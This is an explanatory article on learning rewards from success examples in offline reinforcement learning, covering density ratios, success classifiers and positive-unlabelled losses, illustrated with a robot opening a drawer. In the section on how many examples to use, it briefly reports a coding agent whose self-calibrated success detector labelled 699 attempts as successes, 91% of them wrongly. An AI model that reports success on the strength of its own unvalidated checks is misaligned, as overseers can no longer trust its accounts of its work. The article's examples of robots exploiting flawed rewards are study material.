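# Learning rewards from examples of success in offline reinforcement learning

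## The problem: a log of behaviour, examples of success and no rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number that scores each situation. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must learn from a fixed record of past behaviour, without new trials. Learning is even harder when the record contains no rewards and the only information about the goal is a small set of situations in which it has already been achieved.

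An example of the problem is a robot arm facing a closed drawer. Over several months, operators steered the arm by hand, scripts moved it more or less at random, and half-trained controllers controlled it. A computer stored every camera image and motor command from about 5,000 attempts. Some attempts opened the drawer, but most did not, and nobody recorded which. The engineers now want a controller that opens the drawer reliably. One of them pulls the drawer open by hand and takes twenty photographs through the robot's camera, but would rather not run the arm again until the controller is ready.

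The stored attempts are the unlabelled log, and the photographs are the success examples. These sizes are realistic. In *Contrastive Example-Based Control*, Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) trained simulated arms on logs of 3,966 to 300,578 attempts and 1 to 200 success examples.

### States, actions and values

A state $s$ describes the scene at one moment, here the camera image and the angles of the arm's joints. An action $a$ is the next motor command, which leads to a new state $s'$. The log $\mathcal{D}$ is a large collection of transitions $(s, a, s')$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the controller, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

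Suppose for the moment that a reward $r(s)$ does exist, equal to 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. The discounted return of an attempt adds up its rewards and shrinks each one by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the attempt ends as soon as the drawer opens, opening it after 50 steps gives a return of 0.61 and opening it after 100 steps gives 0.37. Maximising the return therefore also favours opening the drawer sooner.

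The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Most algorithms estimate it with the temporal-difference update, which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, write as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The estimate for the present step moves a little way towards the present reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Over many passes through the log, value travels backwards from the open drawer to the pull on the handle, then to the grip, then to the reach. The pieces can come from different attempts. If one attempt reached the handle and slipped, and another started at the handle and pulled, the update can join them, although no single attempt shows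 the whole job.

State occupancy is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The expected return equals the average reward under this distribution, divided by $1-\gamma$. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing which states to spend time in, which is why pictures of states can specify a task without any actions attached.

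The behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$, is whatever mixture of operators, scripts and controllers produced the log. Behaviour cloning imitates it by supervised learning, without using rewards. It picks the policy that makes the logged actions most probable, maximising the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the log. This works well on expert data, but Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) note in *Critic Regularized Regression* that it easily fails when much of the data is random or irrelevant to the task. On the drawer log, it would produce a controller that mostly fails to open drawers.

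### Why a fixed log is hard to learn from

The weak point of the temporal-difference update is the term $Q(s', \pi(s'))$. The policy may choose an action in state $s'$ that is unlike any the log contains there, and the neural network that represents $Q$ then extrapolates its value. Some of these estimates are too high and some too low, but the policy is trained to choose actions with the highest estimates, so it ends up choosing overestimated ones. The update then copies these overestimates into the values of earlier steps. For instance, the network might assign a high value to wrenching the handle sideways, which nobody ever tried. A robot that was still practising would try it, fail and lower the estimate, but a fixed log provides no such correction.

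Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much damage this does, using a simulated one-legged hopping robot and a standard algorithm of the time, DDPG. In one test, two learners used the same algorithm and trained side by side on identical data for a million steps. One controlled the robot, while the other only received the recordings and did far worse in every trial. In another test, the log came from an already trained expert, and the offline learner soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken while its value estimates diverged. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce learning curves in which performance rises and then collapses, and adding data does not generally prevent the collapse.

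A separate difficulty is that the policy, once it runs, can reach states unlike those in the log. Levine and colleagues consider a favourable case in which every logged state is labelled with the best possible action. Even then, a cloned policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in familiar states can make on the order of $H^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $H$ steps, because one mistake can take it into unfamiliar states where it keeps making more. If the learner could also visit those states and get labels there, the bound would fall to $H\epsilon$. For an attempt of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the worst case would fall from 10 mistakes to 0.1, up to a constant.

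Two remedies dominate the field. A policy constraint keeps the learned policy close to actions found in the log, so the update seldom uses the value of an unfamiliar action. "Close" can mean that the policy must resemble the behaviour policy, or only that it must choose among actions that occur in the log. Levine and colleagues point out that if the log came from random actions, the first requirement keeps the policy nearly random, even though such a log covers every action. The second lets the policy pick the best of them. The other remedy, pessimism, assigns low values to actions and states that the log does not cover, so maximisation no longer favours them.

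Four algorithms that apply these remedies recur in work on success examples:

- CRR (critic-regularised regression), from Wang and colleagues, copies logged actions but keeps only those that the Q-function rates above the policy's own choices, or gives them more weight.
- TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021) introduced in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds a cloning penalty to an existing online algorithm, TD3, so that the policy maximises $\lambda Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2$.
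- CQL, the subject of *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), learns Q-values that form a lower bound on what the policy will really achieve.
- IQL, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), fits an expectile (an average that counts high outcomes more than low ones) to the values of logged actions, and so never has to score an unlogged one.

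These methods are still relevant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an instructional text, presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline. But they still have defects. A policy tied to a poor behaviour policy cannot improve on it much, and too much pessimism steers a policy away from good actions as well as bad ones. Kim and Oh (2026) designed the algorithm in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* partly to reduce this excess pessimism. Fujimoto and Gu also found that every offline algorithm they tested, including their own, produced policies whose results varied widely between episodes and between stopping points in training, so a policy with an acceptable average can still do very badly in some episodes.

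No remedy makes up for missing coverage. If no attempt in the log moved the drawer, an agent cannot learn from the log how to move it. Levine and colleagues assume that the log includes the rewarding states.

Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. *D4RL* (2020) is a collection of fixed datasets for simulated locomotion, manipulation and navigation. *Meta-World* (2019) offers 50 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer. Both include true rewards, which researchers on this problem typically withhold from the learner and use only to score the result. Comparisons across papers need some care, since McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-World+* that numerous undocumented changes to Meta-World prevent a fair comparison of algorithms. *Minari* (2026), a public library of datasets, now hosts data for both benchmarks.

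### What the user supplies, and what it costs

The engineer could have described the task in other ways, such as with demonstrations. A demonstration is a whole recorded trajectory of someone doing the task well. It shows how to reach the goal as well as the goal itself, and if the actions are recorded, it also shows which motor commands to send. However, collecting demonstrations requires an expert who can drive this particular arm through the whole task many times.

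A success example shows the finished state but not the actions that lead to it. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) observes that people often find it easier to arrange a workspace into its finished state than to record a demonstration. They can use both hands even if the robot has only one arm, or find suitable pictures on the internet. *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021) adds that users can be quite bad at the task, provided they can look back and pick out the few moments when they happened to solve it. Eysenbach and colleagues supplied 200 examples per task, while earlier work on images used up to 10,000.

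A single goal state takes even less effort to provide, since it is only one photograph, but it specifies too much. If the photograph shows a blue mug beside the drawer, nothing in it indicates that the mug is irrelevant. Hatch and colleagues give the case of folded laundry, where a set of examples can show that folding matters and the colour of the clothes does not. The engineer's twenty photographs should therefore differ in everything irrelevant to the task, such as the clutter, the lighting and the final position of the arm, because twenty near-identical pictures provide little more information than one.

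Reward labels give the most information and usually take the most work. At 100 images per attempt, someone would have to judge half a million images to label the drawer log. A sensor on the drawer would have avoided that work, but only if someone had fitted it before the recordings began. A reward formula written by hand can reward the wrong behaviour. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for picking up dirt, so it can earn more by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again.

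Hatch and colleagues call the resulting problem offline example-based control. The learner receives a log $\mathcal{D}$ of trajectories from $\pi_\beta$ and a set $\mathcal{S}^*$ of success examples, and it must return the policy with the highest expected return under a reward that neither dataset includes. The problem has no definite answer without an assumption that ties the examples to a reward, and different assumptions can lead to different policies.

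### From online classifiers to offline examples

Replacing rewards with examples is an idea developed in online learning, where the robot can keep practising. The obvious approach was to train a classifier to tell success states from states that a random policy visits, freeze it, and use its output as the reward. Fu and colleagues saw that a learner can exploit such a classifier, just as it can exploit a badly written reward formula, by finding states that score well but aren't successes. Their method, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier as the policy learns, using the current policy's states and actions as negative examples. When the policy finds a state that the classifier wrongly scores highly, that state is added to the negative examples and its score drops.

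The classifier in VICE has a fixed form, $D = p_\theta/(p_\theta + \pi)$, where $p_\theta(s,a)$ is a learned model of success and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to its own action. The reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $\log p_\theta - \log \pi$. The first term scores resemblance to success, and the second adds a bonus for varied behaviour. The user also chooses what success means over time. For example, it could mean that the event happens at every step, so the drawer must stay open, or that it happens at least once, so the drawer only has to be open at some point.

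In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a point three metres away, guided only by 500 success states. Under the every-step objective, it ended at an average distance of 2.71 from the goal with the frozen classifier and 0.64 with VICE. These averages cover only five trials, but the frozen classifier also failed on a pushing task with images, where VICE did well. However, VICE depends on running new trials, which offline learning does not allow. With a fixed log, the negatives must come from old data, and in the drawer log some of the states labelled as negatives show an open drawer.

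Eysenbach and colleagues named example-based control in 2021 and defined its aim as maximising the probability of solving the task at a discounted future time. They used recursive classification to learn values directly from the examples, but the robot still gathered new data in their experiments. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) had already introduced an offline method, ORIL, which learned a reward and passed it to CRR. Hatch and colleagues studied the fully offline problem with success examples in 2023.

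### The choices open to the user

The engineer can start by learning a reward. A success classifier, or some other score, compares each logged image with the photographs and fills in the missing reward for every transition. Any of the four algorithms above can then run unchanged. Both the score and the algorithm are easy to inspect and replace. But training will also optimise the policy for any errors in the score, and Hatch and colleagues note that a reward is hard to learn from few examples.

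Another option is to learn values directly, by estimating how likely success is after a given state and action. This removes the separate reward model and its settings. Hatch and colleagues propose a version that trains the network on the large log and uses the photographs only afterwards, so a shortage of photographs should harm performance less.

Alternatively, the engineer can treat the problem as imitation and reweight the log. The method looks for weights that make the distribution of logged states resemble that of the success examples, then applies weighted behaviour cloning, so that actions leading towards an open drawer count for more. The resulting policy stays near actions in the log, which limits the harm from overestimated values but also limits how far the policy can improve on the logged attempts.

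## What a set of examples says about the reward

The engineer's twenty photographs show what success looks like, but most of the algorithms above need a numerical reward for every logged state. Hatch et al. and Eysenbach et al. both derive rewards from examples by assuming that a state's reward depends on how much more often it appears among the examples than in the log.

### Reading the assumption in both directions

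Let $p_*(s)$ be the share of the success examples that show state $s$, and $p_{\text{log}}(s)$ its share of the log. The assumption is

$$r(s) = c\,\frac{p_*(s)}{p_{\text{log}}(s)},$$

where $c$ is an unknown positive constant. Its size does not affect which policy is best, because it scales every return equally. The fraction is the density ratio.

Someone who already has a reward can use the formula to produce examples. They draw states at random from the log and keep each one with a probability proportional to its reward. If a fully open drawer should have twice the reward of a half-open one, they keep it twice as often. Examples can therefore express any non-negative reward, as long as the log contains the rewarded states. Penalties are awkward to express because, to penalise a broken mug, the user would have to add a constant to every other reward, and so supply examples of all the ordinary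 states in which the mug is whole.

In the other direction, any set of examples implies a reward, including one that nobody intended. Take a log with only four distinct states, and ten success examples:

| State | Share of log | Examples | Implied reward | Reward if one C example is really B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drawer closed, arm away | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: drawer closed, gripper on handle | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.33c |
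| C: drawer open, gripper on handle | 0.08 | 8 | 10c | 8.75c |
| D: drawer open, arm away | 0.02 | 2 | 10c | 10c |

State C appears four times as often as D in the examples, but also four times as often in the log, so both get a reward of $10c$. If $c = 0.1$, the reward is 1 whenever the drawer is open and 0 otherwise, as the engineer wanted.

The last column shows what happens if one of the ten photographs is a mistake and shows a closed drawer. State B now earns $(0.1/0.30)c$, or about $0.33c$, a thirtieth of the reward for D. This is harmless if the robot keeps earning reward for as long as the drawer stays open. With $\gamma = 0.99$, holding the handle of a closed drawer forever would earn more only if D were more than 338 steps away. But if the attempt ends as soon as the drawer opens, success earns at most $10c$, while holding the closed drawer's handle for 100 steps earns about $21c$,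 so the robot does better by leaving the drawer closed. The damage is worse when the mistaken state is rarer in the log. A state that makes up 0.1% of the log would earn $100c$ per step from the same mistake. If the log never contains the state, for example because the engineer's hand is visible in the photograph, the formula divides by zero.

Hatch and colleagues also write that in the tabular case, a state's implied reward is the number of times it occurs among the examples. That would give C a reward of 8 and D a reward of 2, which contradicts the formula they use to derive their algorithm. The two versions agree only if all states occur equally often in the log, because $p_{\text{log}}$ is then a constant that $c$ can absorb. The difference can change behaviour. If C's reward were four times D's, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ it would be worth taking up to 138 extra steps to settle in C instead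 of D.

### The user's sampling distribution

Eysenbach and colleagues reach the formula from a different starting point, the probability that a state solves the task. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid \text{success})}{p_U(s)}\; p_U(\text{success}).$$

The numerator is the distribution of the success examples. The denominator, $p_U(s)$, is the user's sampling distribution, or how often the user visited state $s$, whether or not the task was done there. It is unknown because the user records only the successes. If eight examples show one way of solving the task and two show another, the first way may be more reliable, or the user may have tried it more often.

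People who monitor plant pests have the same problem with sightings from the public. As *The role of passive surveillance and citizen science in plant health* illustrates, 100 sightings mean that 10% of sites have the pest if observers visited 1,000 sites, but only 0.1% if they visited 100,000.

The usual solution is to assume that the user visited states as often as they appear in the log. Replacing $p_U(s)$ with $p_{\text{log}}(s)$ gives the formula above, with $c$ equal to the overall success rate. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that earlier work made this assumption implicitly, and that it often fails when the user and the robot have different abilities. Their example is a person who puts objects away at eye level, while the robot's data come mostly from shelves near the floor. If 90% of the examples show the high shelf and 90% of the relevant logged states show the low one, the high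 shelf gets a reward of $0.9c/0.1 = 9c$ and the low shelf gets $0.1c/0.9 \approx 0.11c$. The reward for the high shelf would be 81 times as large, although the user is equally happy with either.

Research on positive-unlabelled learning, which trains classifiers from positive examples and an unlabelled mixture, makes it easier to see which kinds of bias matter. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*, describe the choice of examples by a propensity $e(s)$, the probability that a positive case in state $s$ receives a label. Substituting their expression for the labelled examples into the reward formula gives

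$$r(s) \propto e(s)\; p(\text{success} \mid s).$$

If the user picks successes completely at random, $e(s)$ is constant and the reward is proportional to the probability of success. If the user prefers clear successes to borderline ones, the reward still ranks the states correctly but is too low for borderline successes. A preference based on anything else, such as the height of a shelf, can make the ranking wrong.

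More examples do not remove this bias. *Bias in presence-only niche models related to sampling effort and species niches* (Botella, Joly and colleagues, 2020) studied it in ecology, where volunteers record plants mostly in places that are easy to reach. In its simulations, when sightings were compared with points spread evenly over the region, the estimated habitat tended towards the product of the true habitat and the volunteers' effort, however many sightings there were. Distributing the comparison points according to that effort removed the bias. For the engineer, this would mean continuing to take photographs while the drawer is closed. Similarly, in *PAKT* (2026), a current robot-learning method, an operator steers the robot and holds down a button whenever the task is done, so the recording also contains unsuccessful states.

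Eysenbach and colleagues also analyse a more cautious treatment. It assumes nothing about $p_U$ and judges each policy under the sampling distribution that makes it look worst. For a policy with state occupancy $d^\pi$, they show that this distribution is proportional to $\sqrt{d^\pi(s)\,p_*(s)}$, and that the probability of success is then

$$p_U(\text{success})\Bigl(\sum_s \sqrt{d^\pi(s)\,p_*(s)}\Bigr)^2.$$

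Maximising this quantity is the same as minimising the squared Hellinger distance between the policy's state occupancy and the examples, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. In the four-state table, a policy that spent all its time in C would score 0.8, one that spent it all in D would score 0.2, and one that split its time 80 to 20 between them would score 1, all multiplied by the same constant. The original formula rates the three policies equally. The cautious objective therefore favours a policy that covers all the examples in proportion to their frequency, and such a policy loses less if some of the examples turn out to be wrong. It still reproduces the wrong ones, so if one photograph in ten were mistaken, the ideal policy would spend a tenth of its time holding the handle of a closed drawer.

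The result describes what a robust policy would look like but does not show that their algorithm finds one. They prove only that a robust policy can be a stable end point if the robot repeatedly collects new data and some policy can match the distribution of the examples exactly. They call this result quite weak, since a policy that matched the examples exactly would have to spend every step in a success state. Their small navigation experiment suggests that the robustness may not carry over to offline use. With a fixed log, the policy went straight to the nearer of two groups of success states. It visited both groups only when it could collect new data, probably because frequent visits to one group raised $p_{\text{log}}$ there and so lowered the reward for returning.

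### What several examples convey that one goal cannot

With a single success example, the problem becomes goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which the policy is trained to reach one given state. That state includes details irrelevant to success, and further examples show which ones can vary.

Additional photographs can quickly rule out irrelevant features. Suppose an image has 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the others. With one photograph, any of the 1,000 could be part of the goal. Across ten photographs, about two will be the same in every picture by chance, and across twenty, almost certainly none will. But this calculation doesn't apply to features that the engineer never changes. If she always works in the evening with the lamp on, even a thousand photographs won't rule out the lamp being on as part of the goal.

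Two experiments test whether policies can use what the examples have in common. Eysenbach and colleagues had a simulated arm reach for an object whose size changed in every episode, so the robot could never exactly reproduce any of the example images. Their method learned the task, although the robot could practise online and the competing methods also made some progress. Hatch and colleagues trained offline on closing a drawer that stood in one of five positions, then moved it to new positions between and beyond those five. Their method did better than a goal-conditioned policy in every case, but its success was lowest beyond the training range. The goal-conditioned policy was also at a disadvantage because it received no goal image for the new position. It had to average the actions it would take for each of the old positions, and that average may not reach any of them.

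### When all the examples share an irrelevant feature

Suppose the drawer is open in 10% of the logged images and the lamp is on in 10%, independently, and that the lamp is on in all twenty example photographs. The lamp then separates the examples from the log exactly as well as the open drawer does, so the data don't show that only the drawer matters. A success classifier that relies on the lamp alone gives a high score to a closed drawer when the lamp is on. One that relies on both fits the data better still, since only 1% of the log shows an open drawer with the lamp on, but it gives a low score to an open drawer when the lamp is off.

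Image classifiers make such mistakes in practice. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) cites one that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. In robotics, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that a classifier had memorised the starting positions of blocks in all 100 demonstrations, so they added a constraint against using irrelevant features.

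A feature shared by the success examples does more harm if the robot can control it. A robot that cannot reach the lamp cannot exploit a reward for light, so the reward only becomes less informative. The arm's pose is more dangerous because the robot can copy it without doing the task. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a simulated arm that was supposed to reach for a target. Its reward, learned from comparisons between pairs of attempts, had picked up irrelevant features, and the arm learned to fold up and spin.

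The benchmarks for success examples have a similar weakness. In the simulated drawer task of Eysenbach and colleagues, every example showed the gripper touching the handle, and in the examples for their lifting task, the gripper was always holding the object. They scored policies by how far the drawer or object moved, so a policy that only copied the gripper's pose would have scored poorly. But touching the handle is a step towards opening the drawer, and the shared pose may have made these tasks easier than they would be with photographs of a drawer someone opened by hand.

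Large pretrained reward models, which score a robot's video against a written instruction, have not removed the problem. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with scores from one such model, Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's check of whether the task was done, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of attempts.

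Robometer gave a success a higher score than a failure in 85% of pairs, but in only 54%, little better than chance, when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. The model was responding to the sight of a drawer opening, which occurs in successes and wrong-drawer failures but not in most other failures. Luo and colleagues confirmed this by redrawing the images with the other drawers back in their original positions before scoring them. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points.

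Other models make related errors. *Robometer* (2026) reports that an earlier model, RoboReward, frequently gave the top score when the robot handled the wrong object. *SOLE-R1* (2026) presents a model that only rarely rewards states that merely look like success, such as a gripper near a handle it has not pulled. These reward models can draw on broad training data and on an instruction that names the target. A classifier trained on twenty photographs has much less information for ruling out a wrong cue.

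### How many examples, and which ones

The number of success examples that researchers use varies widely. Fu and colleagues supplied 1,000 success states for a maze seen from above and 10,000 for pushing an object. Eysenbach and colleagues usually used 200, but performance stayed about the same with 100 for reaching, 20 for pushing and one for opening a drawer. These results are averages over five runs with online practice, so they do not establish a minimum for offline learning. PAKT uses about 1,500 successful and 3,000 unsuccessful images per task, but they come from short recordings, in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

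A small set of examples can miss a state by chance. In the four-state table, D should supply a fifth of the examples. A random set of ten would miss it 11% of the time, and D would then earn no reward. A set of twenty would miss it about 1% of the time. A small set also gives little chance to discover how a score will fail. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents in robotics, describes a coding agent that calibrated its own success detector on sixteen episodes. The detector later classified 699 attempts as successes, and 91% of those classifications were wrong.

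After the first few dozen examples, varying them deliberately probably helps more than adding more. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent in a platform game learned to collect the coin, as intended, once the coin's position varied even slightly during training. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf and chose its movement partly by the colour of the background. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers rebalanced its demonstrations to weaken the link between colour and movement. That robot learned by imitation, without a success classifier, but the misleading correlation also came from its data.

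Changing one thing at a time also helps. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tried to teach a simulated robot to keep away from a laptop with a cup beside it. When they corrected the robot by moving its arm, every model they tested learned to avoid the cup too. When they moved the laptop and left the robot's path unchanged, one model learned to avoid only the laptop. That model relied on hand-built descriptions of the objects. The other models still did worse, so better examples did not make up for an unsuitable model.

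The engineer should therefore look through the log before taking photographs. A feature shared by all the examples does little harm if it is also common in the log, because it hardly separates the two sets. For instance, showing the gripper on the handle in every photograph is fairly safe if the log contains many failed pulls. If the lamp was off during most of the recordings, having it on in every photograph is not safe, so some photographs should show the open drawer with the lamp off.

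## Training a success classifier when the log hides successes

In the four-state table, counting was enough to find the density ratio $p_*(s)/p_{\text{log}}(s)$. Counting fails with camera images because no two are exactly alike, so each photograph would appear once among the examples and never in the log. The usual solution is to train a success classifier to tell the photographs from the logged images. Here the classifier is a neural network $D(s)$ that gives each image a score between 0 and 1. The problem is that some of the logged images also show an open drawer.

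### How a classifier reveals the density ratio

Each training step takes equal numbers of photographs and logged images and adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(D) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_*}[-\log D(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_{\text{log}}}[-\log(1-D(s))].$$

The first term is large when photographs get low scores, and the second is large when logged images get high ones. A single state $s$ contributes $-p_*(s)\log D(s) - p_{\text{log}}(s)\log(1-D(s))$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(s)$ to zero gives the best possible score, and the density ratio follows from it:

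$$D(s) = \frac{p_*(s)}{p_*(s)+p_{\text{log}}(s)}, \qquad \frac{D(s)}{1-D(s)} = \frac{p_*(s)}{p_{\text{log}}(s)}.$$

A score of 0.5 means a state is equally common in both sets, and 0.8 means it is four times as common among the examples. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) adds a term to stabilize the classifier, which is unstable early in training, but still computes its imitation weights as $D/(1-D)$.

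The equal numbers matter because drawing from a single pool of 20 photographs and 500,000 logged images would make the odds $D/(1-D)$ 25,000 times smaller, and nearly every score would be close to zero.

### Why a perfect fit is useless

The loss treats every logged image as a failure, so the logged images of an open drawer, which are successes, are false negatives.

With unlimited data, false negatives would do limited harm. Suppose a quarter of the log consists of successes that look like the examples. Then no state can be more than four times as common among the examples as in the log, so no score can exceed 0.8. An open drawer would score 0.8 instead of 1, but still higher than a closed one.

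A large network can memorise the twenty photographs, giving each a score of 1 and every logged image a score of 0. This reduces the loss to zero, its lowest possible value, because no image belongs to both sets. But the policy learns from the log, where every transition now has a reward of zero, including those in which the drawer opened, so all policies look equally good. The scores are useful only if the network cannot tell a photographed open drawer from a logged one.

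Żołna and colleagues observed this kind of memorisation in robots that learned by practising. An ordinary classifier's scores for its training demonstrations approached 1, while 25 unseen demonstrations scored below 0.5. They also tested the extreme case by giving every demonstrated frame a reward of 1 and every frame of the robot's own attempts a reward of 0. On a simple lifting task, the robot earned about half as much true reward as it did with their method. With two irrelevant blocks on the table, it made no progress.

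### Correcting the loss for hidden successes

Positive-unlabelled learning drops the assumption that the log contains only failures. Let $\eta$ be the share of logged states that are successes, and $p_{\text{fail}}$ the distribution of the failures. If the logged successes look like the examples, then

$$p_{\text{log}}(s) = \eta\, p_*(s) + (1-\eta)\, p_{\text{fail}}(s).$$

With a set of labelled failures, the engineer would minimise $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_*}[-\log D] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{fail}}}[-\log(1-D)]$. She has no such set, but the mixture equation gives $(1-\eta)\,p_{\text{fail}} = p_{\text{log}} - \eta\, p_*$. She can therefore compute the loss from treating the whole log as failures and subtract the part due to the hidden successes, which the photographs let her estimate:

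$$L_{\text{PU}}(D) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_*}[-\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{log}}}[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_*}[-\log(1-D)].$$

Minimising this at each state gives

$$D(s) = \frac{\eta\, p_*(s)}{p_{\text{log}}(s)},$$

which is the reward formula from the previous section with $c = \eta$.

The table below compares the two losses when $\eta = 0.25$:

| State | $p_*$ | $p_{\text{fail}}$ | $p_{\text{log}}$ | Cross-entropy score | Positive-unlabelled score |
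|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal state | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Failure state | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.1525 | 0.06 | 0.016 |

Both losses rank the goal state first, but cross-entropy gives the failure state a higher score relative to the goal state. If the score is used as the reward, 13 steps in the failure state earn as much as one step in the goal state under cross-entropy, compared with 54 steps under the corrected loss.

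If a cross-entropy classifier were ideal, computing $\eta D/(1-D)$ from its output $D$ after training would give the same correction. Changing the loss is worthwhile mainly because real classifiers memorise their training data, but the changed loss, as written, does not prevent memorisation and can even encourage it.

### When the corrected loss has no lower bound

Suppose that the engineer sets $\eta$ to 0.5 by mistake. At the goal state, $\eta\,p_*$ is now 0.25, which is more than the 0.14 that the whole log contains. The state's contribution to the loss becomes

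$$-0.25 \log D + 0.11 \log(1-D).$$

The loss at this state is $-0.23$ at $D = 0.9$, $-0.76$ at $D = 0.999$, and $-1.52$ at $D = 0.999999$. It falls without limit as the score approaches 1, so training never converges and can keep reducing the loss at this state while neglecting the others.

The loss has a lower bound only if $\eta\,p_*(s) \le p_{\text{log}}(s)$ at every state, so $\eta$ can be at most 0.28 here. Unrepresentative examples can break this condition even when $\eta$ is right. In the four-state table, the drawer was open in 10% of the log, but only 2% of the log had the drawer open and the arm away. If all the photographs showed the arm away, $\eta\,p_*$ would be 0.10 at that state and $p_{\text{log}}$ only 0.02.

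A flexible network can also make the loss diverge when $\eta$ is right and the examples are representative. The individual photographs do not occur in the log, so the network can raise their scores towards 1 without raising the score of any logged image. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, saw the training loss go below zero while the error on new data rose. Their repair starts from the fact that the last two terms of the loss estimate $1-\eta$ times the loss on failures, which cannot be negative. They therefore put a floor under it:

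$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_*}[-\log D] + \max\Bigl\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{log}}}[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_*}[-\log(1-D)]\Bigr\}.$$

The floor alone does not prevent memorisation, since a network that had memorised both sets would also bring this version of the loss to zero. The update rule is therefore designed to counteract it. For each small batch of images, the algorithm computes the difference inside the braces and takes an ordinary training step if it is not too far below zero. Otherwise it takes a step that increases the difference, which raises the scores of logged images and lowers those of the photographs.

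The correction makes the classifier give part of the log scores similar to those of the examples. If the photographs score 0.99, labelling one as a negative would give a loss of 4.6. With $\eta = 0.25$, the logged images must then have an average loss of at least 1.15. If the failures score close to 0, about a quarter of the logged images must score about 0.99. The correction prevents divergence but does not fix a wrong $\eta$. For example, a value of 0.5 would push half of the log towards high scores.

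Kiryo and colleagues tested the correction on four datasets of digits, news articles, photographs and numerical data, with 1,000 labelled positives in each. Only the uncorrected loss overfitted. They also tried values of $\eta$ up to 20% too low or too high. Low values did more harm than high ones, and on some datasets a slightly high value worked best. They attribute this to a higher $\eta$ making the floor apply more often.

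These experiments were easier than the drawer problem because positives made up 40% to 50% of each collection. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) redesigns the non-negative loss for data whose classes differ in size. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) applies the standard non-negative loss to offline reinforcement learning.

### Estimating the share of successes

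The photographs and the log do not determine $\eta$. If a quarter of the log consists of successes, the data are equally consistent with a tenth, with the remaining successes counted among the "failures". Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* that an estimate needs a further assumption, that the failures do not contain a hidden share of the positive distribution. Under this assumption, the right $\eta$ is the largest one the data allow, which is the minimum of $p_{\text{log}}(s)/p_*(s)$ over all states.

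Their method, best bin estimation, uses a classifier to find this smallest ratio. The classifier scores held-out photographs and logged images. For each threshold, the method divides the share of logged images above the threshold by the share of photographs above it, then picks the lowest ratio, with an allowance for thresholds that few images exceed. Suppose the true share $\eta$ is 10%, and 40% of successes score above 0.9 but no failures do. Then 4% of the log exceeds the threshold, and the estimate is $0.04/0.40 = 0.10$. If 1% of failures also exceed it, the estimate rises to 0.12. The method therefore overestimates $\eta$ unless some threshold isolates successes. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes a similar upward bias in another family of estimators and a penalty that removes it.

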